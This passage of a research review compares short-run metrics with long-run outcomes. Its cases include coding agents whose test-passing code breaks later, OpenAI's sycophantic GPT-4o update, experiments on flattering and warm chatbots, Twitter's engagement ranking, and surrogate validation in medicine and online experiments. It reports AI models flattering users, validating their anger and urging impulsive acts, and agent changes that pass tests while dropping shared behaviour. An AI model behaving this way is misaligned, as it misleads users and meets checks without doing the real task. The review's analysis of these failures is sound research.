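A CodeThread agent rewrites whole functions from a description, and the next task depends on those functions. The rewrite can lose any behaviour of the original code that neither the description nor the tests mention, which would explain why error handling mattered so much in CodeThread. In SWE-Maintain the agent edits code that already works. The developers' own changes had a median of 17 lines, so the agent's changes probably also preserve most of the program's undocumented behaviour. About a quarter of the later changes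 were also unrelated to the earlier ones. But these differences don't explain why the agent's history in SWE-Maintain was more likely to help when its earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed.

The two studies also used different models. SWE-Maintain used GPT-5.6-Luna and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, while CodeThread used older models, one of which, GPT-5, showed no overall gap. Running the same models through both study designs would show how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

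Passing tests also shows only that code handles what those tests check. In one SWE-Maintain episode, an agent had to make a scheduling program run under Python 3. The developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project relied on the shared definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. So agent code that passes its tests can cause problems later in SWE-Maintain too, though this didn't happen often enough to lower the average.

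Neither paired study can show whether the erosion in SlopCodeBench matters, because in both of them people had designed the program and written most of it. The indicator may worsen without the code becoming harder to change. Its near-zero correlation with the next stage's pass rate supports this, as does the fact that cleaner code did not raise GPT 5.5's results. Alternatively, the code may become harder to change only for people, since agents may cope with a 240-line function that would slow a person down. None of the three studies tested this by having people make the next change.

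The other possibility is a decline too slow to show up in short episodes, like that of the company in the earlier example that neglects upkeep. In SWE-Maintain the agent inherits only one or two of its own changes, so a loss of a quarter of a point per change would fit inside the interval of −0.5 to +6.1. If such losses added up, the success rate would be 25 points lower after a hundred changes, which a busy team can make in a month.

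### A longer test

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need two long histories of the same program that differ in how much the code has eroded. They could have an agent make the same 50 successive changes twice, once under ordinary instructions and once with regular time set aside for restructuring. A third history written by people would let researchers compare agents with them, but would cost far more.

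After 5, 10, 20 and 50 changes, the researchers would fix any failing tests with the smallest edits they could, so that inherited failures couldn't explain a difference between the programs. They would then give agents and engineers copies of each program and the same new tasks, and record how often they succeeded and how long they took. Whoever writes the tasks shouldn't see either program, and the tests should check only external behaviour. Otherwise one program could have the same advantage that the human code may have had in CodeThread.

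If the two programs were still equally easy to change after 50 changes, erosion would be a poor indicator of how hard code is to maintain, at least over that many changes. If a difference appeared gradually, three-step episodes would be too short to detect it. If the engineers alone had more trouble with the eroded program, erosion would matter to any owner who expects people to maintain the code.

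This is feasible with agents. If outcomes differed about as often as in SWE-Maintain's last group, roughly 450 pairs at each point would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point gap. Few researchers could pay engineers to do 450 pairs of tasks, so in studies with engineers, hours per task would be a better measure than success or failure.

### Evidence from working projects

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes by AI agents without knowing who had written them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes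 that passed the tests.

Poor code quality was one of the reviewers' main reasons for rejecting changes, but they also rejected some that broke other code or didn't fix the problem. So the tests had missed ordinary mistakes as well as possible maintenance problems. When reviewers reject code for its quality, they are predicting that it will cause trouble later, and METR did not follow the code to check. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

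Surveys cover more of what happens after release. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reviews a year of work by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, and says that AI raises throughput but often makes delivery less stable. One of DORA's measures of stability is the rework rate, which RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, describes as the share of a team's releases that are unplanned and made because of problems in the live system. In a passage that RedMonk quotes, DORA estimates that of two people working in the same circumstances, the one who uses AI more will report less stable delivery but better code quality.

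People's impression of their own code can thus improve while delivery gets worse. But delivery can become unstable without the code becoming harder to change. Teams that use AI may release more changes at once, or check them less carefully. Rework is also closer to SWE-Maintain's failing tests than to erosion, because it counts faults that somebody has already noticed.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives more alarming figures from the company's own data on 22,000 developers, including a 242.7% rise in incidents per accepted change. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The same data also show 31% more changes being accepted without any review, which could explain some of the incidents even if the code were as easy to maintain as before.

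## What happened when products were optimised for approval or engagement?

A company that runs a chatbot or a social network can compare two versions of its product within days on thumbs-up ratings, return visits or time spent on each post. Long-run health is harder to define here than in software. It means something like whether users end up better off by their own standards, which may depend on their friendships, their mood or whether their beliefs are true. Most of these change slowly and where the company can't observe them.

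### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

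OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a useful signal can easily do this by accident, because it reduces the relative weight of the existing ones.

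Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured it.

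OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, but changed its mind after two days of monitoring. The monitoring included user feedback, so users' reactions did contain evidence of the problem, but the earlier A/B test had not revealed it.

The company then changed its launch criteria. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a release even when the only evidence is a rough proxy or a tester's impression, and even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for volunteers and more weight on long-term user satisfaction. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model that August, was less sycophantic.

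The episode is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Neither account gives figures for how much better the update did in the A/B test, how much more sycophantic it was, or how it affected users. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so that signal's role remains a plausible guess. The accounts do establish that the update passed on the usual metrics and that the company judged it unfit within days.

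### Do people reward flattery that harms them?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery was, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all the posts. Eleven widely used AI models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

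Two experiments followed. In the first, 804 people read a made-up dispute and a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot modified to be either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

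Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, the difference in behaviour must have caused both results. Approval rose, while willingness to make amends, which matters to people's relationships, fell. But the researchers measured intentions a few minutes after a chat and didn't check who later apologised. They also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to give way. And because the experiment compared only two versions of the chatbot, it can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more conciliatory.

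Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They defined these as conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. For example, one group of users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and appeared to send the answers word for word.

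They used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when the user had acted on the chatbot's guidance in a way that didn't fit their own values. In those transcripts, users often expressed regret, for example because they had sent a message that Claude wrote and then felt that it didn't sound like them. Users can therefore report harm with a thumbs-down once they notice it, but people who have come to believe something false usually haven't noticed.

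This comparison is weaker than an experiment, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People may give higher ratings after long personal conversations, although Sharma and colleagues found the pattern in every subject area. They also accept that some people may really want to defer to an AI.

High ratings for disempowering conversations don't guarantee that training will produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, drew 32 replies to each from a Claude model, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strictly did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The classifier that judged the replies was noisy, so it may have missed a small effect. Still, the result fits OpenAI's account, in which a broader reward signal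 had restrained sycophancy until other signals diluted that signal.

### Twitter's engagement ranking

Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger for two minutes or engage in other ways. The company's randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a list of the newest posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether people also preferred the posts the ranking showed them, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

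In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each one, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets within each person removes the common objection that angry feeds only reflect a taste for following angry people.

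Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.27). They were also more hostile to the other political side (0.24) and made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). They made readers slightly happier too, because the algorithm favoured emotional posts in general.

The researchers measured stated preference by asking participants whether they wanted to see tweets like a given one. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred those from the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. So engagement and stated preference conflicted only for politics, where the algorithm also amplified anger most.

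The audit can't show lasting harm because it captured one moment per session and recorded only immediate reactions to single tweets. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which other researchers changed people's ranking algorithms and, up to three months later, detected no significant effect on how hostile they felt towards the other political side. Those experiments could miss effects that reach every user. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, which makes the platform more hostile for everyone, however their own feed is sorted.

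### Chatbot use and wellbeing over a month

The largest body of evidence on health itself comes from month-long chatbot trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

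People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. Heavy use may not have caused this, because people chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose relationship breaks down in the second week may well become lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more. Adjusting for starting levels can't account for a breakup that happens after the study begins.

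The trial assigned voices at random. People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Among people with equal usage, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent. But the engaging voice also made people talk longer, and comparing people with equal usage leaves out any harm from that extra time. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all was good or bad for people.

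A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen users. Automated classifiers found more emotional language in the heavy users' conversations. In a survey that drew 4,076 replies, the differences between the groups were small, with heavy users slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Here, too, the two groups may have differed before they started using ChatGPT.

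Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative trial, because they randomised the chatbot's behaviour itself (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting measured amounts of this direction, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

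| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session (0–100) | about +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session (0–100) | about +4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
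| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

The intervals for health rule out all but very small average effects, in either direction, over a month of short conversations. The gap between metric and health grew without health falling. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting appeal almost threefold.

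Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm versions scored highest for both engagement and attachment, and that very warm ones put people off. Choosing the version with the best ratings would therefore also have selected the one people found hardest to give up. When they placed 100 existing models on the same scale, the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to that peak.

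They also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it were rising or falling. Of these people, 23.0% showed the worrying pattern of liking it less while growing sadder at parting from it. That figure means little alone, since a quarter of people would show this pattern if both trends were pure noise. The difference between versions is better evidence, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

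The topic of conversation also had a small effect. After a month of daily conversations, people who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation, at the start of the month, those who discussed politics were doing a little better at the end and those who discussed their feelings were doing about the same. The researchers interpreted this as a missed benefit rather than harm, although they hadn't randomly assigned people to have one conversation or a month of daily ones.

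### How often do developers find signs of harm?

Averages can hide severe harm to a few people, and only the developers have enough conversations to look for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates.

| Sign | Source | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) | 0.07% of weekly users |
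| Explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Severe potential for false beliefs | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% of conversations |
| User appears to have adopted a false belief | Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% of conversations |
| User appears to have acted against their own values | Sharma and colleagues | 0.018% of conversations |

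Sharma and colleagues cite roughly 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people. The two developers' figures aren't comparable, since one counts people and the other counts conversations, and they define harm differently.

Both companies found these cases with automated classifiers. OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like. It warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. It had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and when a condition is this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even with an accurate detector. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so some uncertainty would remain even if experts read everything.

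Anthropic's figures come from 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's. Sharma and colleagues count cases graded moderate or severe, so an error of one level can add a mild case to their total. The last two rates in the table are probably too low, because a user who regrets something may never return to the chat to mention it.

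None of these rates shows that a chatbot caused anything. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so any service this large will have many distressed users. To estimate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without it. In Anthropic's data, the share of rated conversations with disempowering potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in the kind of people who leave ratings.

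OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its guides by 65% to 80%. It had used the same guides to train the model, so compliance with them is now part of the task metric, just as complexity would be if the software company in the running example penalised it during training. The clinicians, whose ratings are a more independent check, found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o. Both figures describe what the model writes, and OpenAI hasn't reported whether users fared better. Its newer pre-release tests for emotional reliance and mental health don't show this either. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

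### Should products follow what people do or what they say they want?

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, inferred from people's choices, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Many critics of engagement metrics argue that clicks and viewing time capture impulses, and that companies should give people what they say they want on reflection.

The case for engagement is stronger than its critics often allow. People have limited time, and those who keep returning to a product may know something about its value to them that no researcher has measured. Surveys take little effort to answer, and people can describe the reader they would like to be. Twitter's algorithm did choose tweets that people rated slightly higher overall. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the largest group, 45.2% of participants, both liked the chatbot more and missed it more as the month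 went on, as we would expect with a valuable product.

Ranking by stated preferences can also be bad for other people. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. The new list was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. The list also removed hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards the other side about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards the other side fell sharply without narrowing what people saw. That improvement required a judgement about what is good for public life, which neither clicks nor survey answers had supplied. The test provides little evidence about what a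 whole platform would look like, because each list was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them originally picked for engagement.

The chatbot cases don't fit the critics' account either, because a thumbs-up is a stated preference. The quality ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected were also stated preferences, and they favoured the flattering chatbot. In these cases, how much people knew when they answered mattered more than whether their preferences were stated. Someone who has just read a comforting reply knows that it was comforting, but may find out whether it was good advice only after acting on it, when the company has usually stopped asking for feedback.

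A company could ask users for ratings again a month later, and OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction is a step towards this. In Kirk's trial, later ratings would have corrected much of the early advantage of the warm versions. They would have corrected less among the Claude users who adopted false beliefs, because most of those who had acted on such a belief still held it and expressed no regret.

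## How can a short-run measure be validated against a long-run outcome?

A company can't collect a second round of ratings until the month is over, but it has to make most decisions sooner. People therefore judge interventions by a surrogate, S, a short-run measure used in place of the long-run outcome H. Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades, and one medical trial shows that a plausible surrogate can fail badly.

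### Drugs that calmed the heart and raised deaths

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats, and those people are more likely to die suddenly. By the late 1980s doctors had drugs that could suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether this prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It enrolled patients with mild or no symptoms who had at least six extra beats an hour.

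The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those in whom a drug had suppressed the extra beats. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 had passed this stage by March 1989 and received either a drug or a placebo. So everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

| Drug and period | Outcome | On the drug | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide, early count | Deaths | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
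| Encainide or flecainide, early count | Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Encainide or flecainide, final count | Deaths | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| Moricizine, first 14 days | Deaths or cardiac arrests | 17 of 665 (2.6%) | 3 of 660 (0.5%) |

The early counts come from the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), which covers an average of ten months, and the final death counts come from Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. In those first ten months there was about one extra death for every 22 patients who took encainide or flecainide, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. A second trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of both trials, explains that the investigators ended the second one early too, because of the deaths in the first two weeks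 and because a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

Only a count of deaths in randomised groups revealed the harm from encainide and flecainide. The final analysis found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, angina or repeat heart attacks, and it could not establish how the drugs killed people.

The correlation that had motivated the trial was real, but it compared people who had many extra beats with people who had few, and the two groups may also differ in how badly their hearts are damaged. Doctors needed to know how the same people's survival changes when a drug removes the beats. A correlation across individuals can't show this because, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the drug may reduce the beats without changing whatever linked them to survival.

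### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. *PROXIMA* (2026), which presents a method for auditing short-run metrics, describes his criteria as conditions under which the effect on a surrogate can replace the effect on the true outcome. Let Z be 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for people who don't. The treatment must affect S, and S must carry information about H. The central condition is that

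P(H | S, Z) = P(H | S).

The condition means that once we know a person's S, also knowing which treatment they received does not improve our prediction of their H. If the condition holds and the relation between S and H is linear, the treatment's effect on H equals its effect on S times the slope of that line. A treatment that raises S can then lower H only if the slope is negative.

The main weakness is that checking the condition requires data on H for both groups, and with those data researchers can estimate the effect on H directly. The check is also easy to pass by accident, because it succeeds when researchers find no remaining difference between the treatment groups, and a small trial will often miss a real difference. Finally, the condition is specific to a treatment, so a surrogate may satisfy it for one drug and fail for the next, which may affect H in some other way.

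### A surrogate with the wrong sign

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) uses the term surrogate paradox for cases where the effect on a short-run surrogate has the opposite sign to the long-run effect. This can happen with an ordinary surrogate. Suppose a drug raises a surrogate S by 2, and each unit of S adds 1 to health, but the drug also reduces health by 3 through a route that doesn't involve S. Its total effect on health is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1.

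The table shows three patients as they would be with and without the drug.

| Patient | S without | H without | S with | H with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

S and H correlate perfectly within both the untreated and the treated group, and the correlation across all six rows of data is still 0.66. Yet the drug raises the average S and lowers the average H. Prentice's condition detects the problem, but we have to measure H to check it. An untreated patient with an S of 3 has a health of 3, while a treated patient with the same S has a health of 0.

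The sign can also reverse without a second route, if the treatment affects people differently. Suppose each unit of S adds 1 to health in half the patients and has no effect on health in the other half. If the drug lowers S by 1 in the first half and raises it by 3 in the second, average S rises by 1 but average health falls by 0.5. This is one reason to check a surrogate separately in different groups, as *PROXIMA* does for users of online products.

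### Comparing effects across many trials

A better test asks whether interventions that had larger effects on S also had larger effects on H. Each past trial then supplies a single point: its effect on the surrogate, ΔS, and its effect on the outcome, ΔH. Because each trial assigned treatments at random, neither effect reflects differences between the kinds of people who happen to have high or low S. Researchers fit a line through the points,

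ΔH = a + b · ΔS + e,

where e is the part of the effect on H that the effect on S doesn't predict. For a new trial that has measured only an effect x on the surrogate, the 95% prediction interval for its effect on H is

a + b · x ± t · τ · √( 1 + 1/k + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ).

Here τ is the standard deviation of e, k is the number of past trials, x̄ is their average effect on S, and t is a multiplier close to 2. The 1 under the root represents the scatter of individual interventions around the line. The other two terms represent uncertainty about the line and shrink as trials accumulate.

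The software company could do this with versions of its coding agent. It would randomly assign projects to the old or the new version, then score how easily an engineer makes a small follow-up change a week later (S) and a fixed list of changes a year later (H). Suppose it has done this for 20 versions, with enough projects to ignore sampling noise. The effects on S have a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1. The fitted line has a = 0 and b = 0.5, and τ is 0.4, so the effects on S and H have a correlation of 0.79.

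| New version's effect on S | Predicted effect on H | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.36 to 1.36 |
| 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.00 to 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.12 to 1.88 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 4.3 |

After a typical 1-point improvement in S, H could rise or fall, even though most people would call 0.79 a good correlation. The company can be reasonably confident of a benefit only if S rises by more than about 1.75 points. More trials of the same kind would hardly change this, because most of the interval's width comes from τ. The formula assumes that the line continues as far as the last row, which lies five standard deviations from the average past effect, so that row is less safe than it looks.

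Drug regulators often have to act before trials have measured a drug's long-run effects, with mixed results. Simvastatin came into use because it lowers cholesterol, and about five years later a trial showed that it also reduces heart disease. The US regulator approved bevacizumab for breast cancer after it delayed the disease's progression, but later revoked the approval.

### The surrogate index

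Online companies have an advantage over medicine because the largest run tens of thousands of randomised experiments a year, but they also need results sooner. Drawing on a workshop with 26 participants from 15 platforms and 4 universities, Sigerson and colleagues say experiments usually last between three days and three months. The outcomes that platforms care about take quarters or years to appear.

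The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed the surrogate index, a method for estimating a treatment's long-run effect from short-run measures. A company first takes records of people whose short-run behaviour and long-run outcome are both known, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from several short-run measures. It then runs a short experiment, uses the model to predict each participant's long-run outcome, and subtracts the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

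Using several measures can resolve the paradox above. If the drug's harmful route also raises blood pressure by 1 unit, and each unit of increase lowers health by 3 units, an index that weights the measures correctly gives the true effect, 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1.

The method depends on three assumptions, besides a properly randomised experiment:

- The short-run measures must capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome.
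- Nothing unmeasured may influence both the short-run measures and the outcome in the old records.
- The relation between them must be the same in the experiment as in those records.

Many of the workshop's participants doubted these assumptions for their own platforms. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, regardless of what the company changes, so historical data overstate how much short-run use affects long-run use. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which a range of methods based on such data often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. A permanent product change also breaks the first assumption, because it continues to affect users after the experiment ends.

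An index can also look more certain than it should. Predictions vary less than real outcomes, especially when the short-run measures explain little, so the difference between two average predictions has a narrow confidence interval. That interval does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested a simple index at Netflix on 1,098 treatment arms from 200 experiments. They predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome on the first 14 days, then compared the treatment effects estimated from those predictions with the 63-day effects. They report that the two led to the same conclusion (significantly positive, significantly negative or neither) about 95% of the time. Of the arms that a team using the index would have launched, 79% had a significantly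 positive effect at 63 days and none had a significantly negative one. The index identified 65% of all the arms with a significantly positive 63-day effect.

These results are good, but less impressive than the 95% agreement suggests. About 79% of arms had no significant effect at 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report that 86.5% of arms had no significant effect on the index. If both shares are right, the verdicts must differ in at least 7.5% of arms, so the agreement can't exceed 92.5%. Some of the agreement is also built in, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

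Still, their case for short tests is reasonable. If Netflix switched from two-month to two-week tests, it would need to run about 53% more of them to find as many winners, and in principle it could run four times as many.

### How often do long-run effects reverse?

Most workshop participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other.

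The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list mostly involve content quality, where a conflict between a metric and health would be most likely. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking, including those that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or sensational, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, their time on the site fell at first but had risen a year later.

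All three experiments would have led to the wrong decision if the company had stopped them after a few weeks. It's hard to say how rare such cases are, because long experiments are expensive, so companies reserve them for unusual changes, and teams stop experiments early when a change looks clearly bad. Sigerson and colleagues accept that systematic public evidence is scarce.

The long-run outcome in this work is nearly always continued use or revenue. A surrogate that predicts whether people will still use a chatbot in six months may be useless for predicting whether they will be lonelier by then. The same methods can work for health, but a company first has to measure health in at least some experiments.

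### Learning a surrogate from past experiments

Companies that have completed many experiments can use them, rather than old records, to learn which short-run effects went along with long-run ones. The industry calls the short-run measures proxy metrics and the long-run outcome the north star. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare rules for launching a change by how much each would have raised the north star in total. Netflix adopted a new proxy metric as a result.

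A good proxy needs two properties that tend to conflict, which Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) call sensitivity and directionality in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the proxy shows a significant effect. Directionality is how well the proxy's short-run effects match the long-run effects on the north star metric. They compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, where the north star was the number of daily users. More sensitive metrics had lower directionality. The short-run value of the north star itself had the highest directionality and the lowest sensitivity.

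Zito and colleagues then searched for weighted averages of metrics that couldn't improve on one property without getting worse on the other, and chose one as their proxy. Over the next six months they checked it on more than 500 new experiments. It reacted 8.5 times as often as the short-run north star. When the later effect on the north star was significant, the proxy had detected it about 72% of the time, against about 40% for the short-run north star. The proxy never moved in the opposite direction to a significant later effect, though in other analyses it did so in under 1% of experiments. However, in the experiments used to build the proxy, the "long-term" value was the average over the last week of a 30-day test, so these results are evidence about effects over weeks rather than years.

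### Noise that looks like agreement

A plot of estimated effects from past experiments can make a poor proxy look good, because both estimates in each experiment come from the same users. If chance puts more enthusiastic people in the treatment group, clicks and return visits will both be higher there, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a company can see this by randomly assigning its users to fake treatments. These have no effect, yet across many of them the estimated effects on two related metrics will correlate strongly.

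*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated data to show how much correlated noise can inflate the apparent correlation between a proxy and a north star metric. The true effects on the two metrics each have a variance of 0.01 and correlate at 0.2. The noise in each estimate has a variance of 0.02, and the two noise terms correlate at 0.7. The covariance of the estimates is therefore 0.002 + 0.014 = 0.016, and each has a variance of 0.03, so they correlate at 0.53, more than twice the true correlation of 0.2. Tripuraneni and colleagues say the example exaggerates, but many real proxies at Google had noise that correlated with the north star's at about 0.6.

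Adding more experiments doesn't remove the bias from noise, but making each experiment larger reduces it, because each estimate is then less noisy. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) proves that as the number of experiments grows, the covariance of the estimates converges to the true covariance plus the covariance of the noise. With ten times as many users in each experiment, the correlation in the example would be 0.28.

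Randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves removes the bias without extra users. Analysts estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the north star from the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so in the example the covariance between these estimates would average the true 0.002. Comparing each metric with itself across the halves gives its true variance, which is 0.01 for both. Dividing the covariance by 0.01 then recovers the correlation of 0.2.

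Zhang's test at Netflix compared 14-day and 63-day effects in the same users, without splitting them in this way, so some of the agreement probably came from chance differences between the groups.

### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment

Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its estimated effect, which a team will see, and the true effect on the north star, which the team won't:

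Q = ρ / √(1 + v/σ²).

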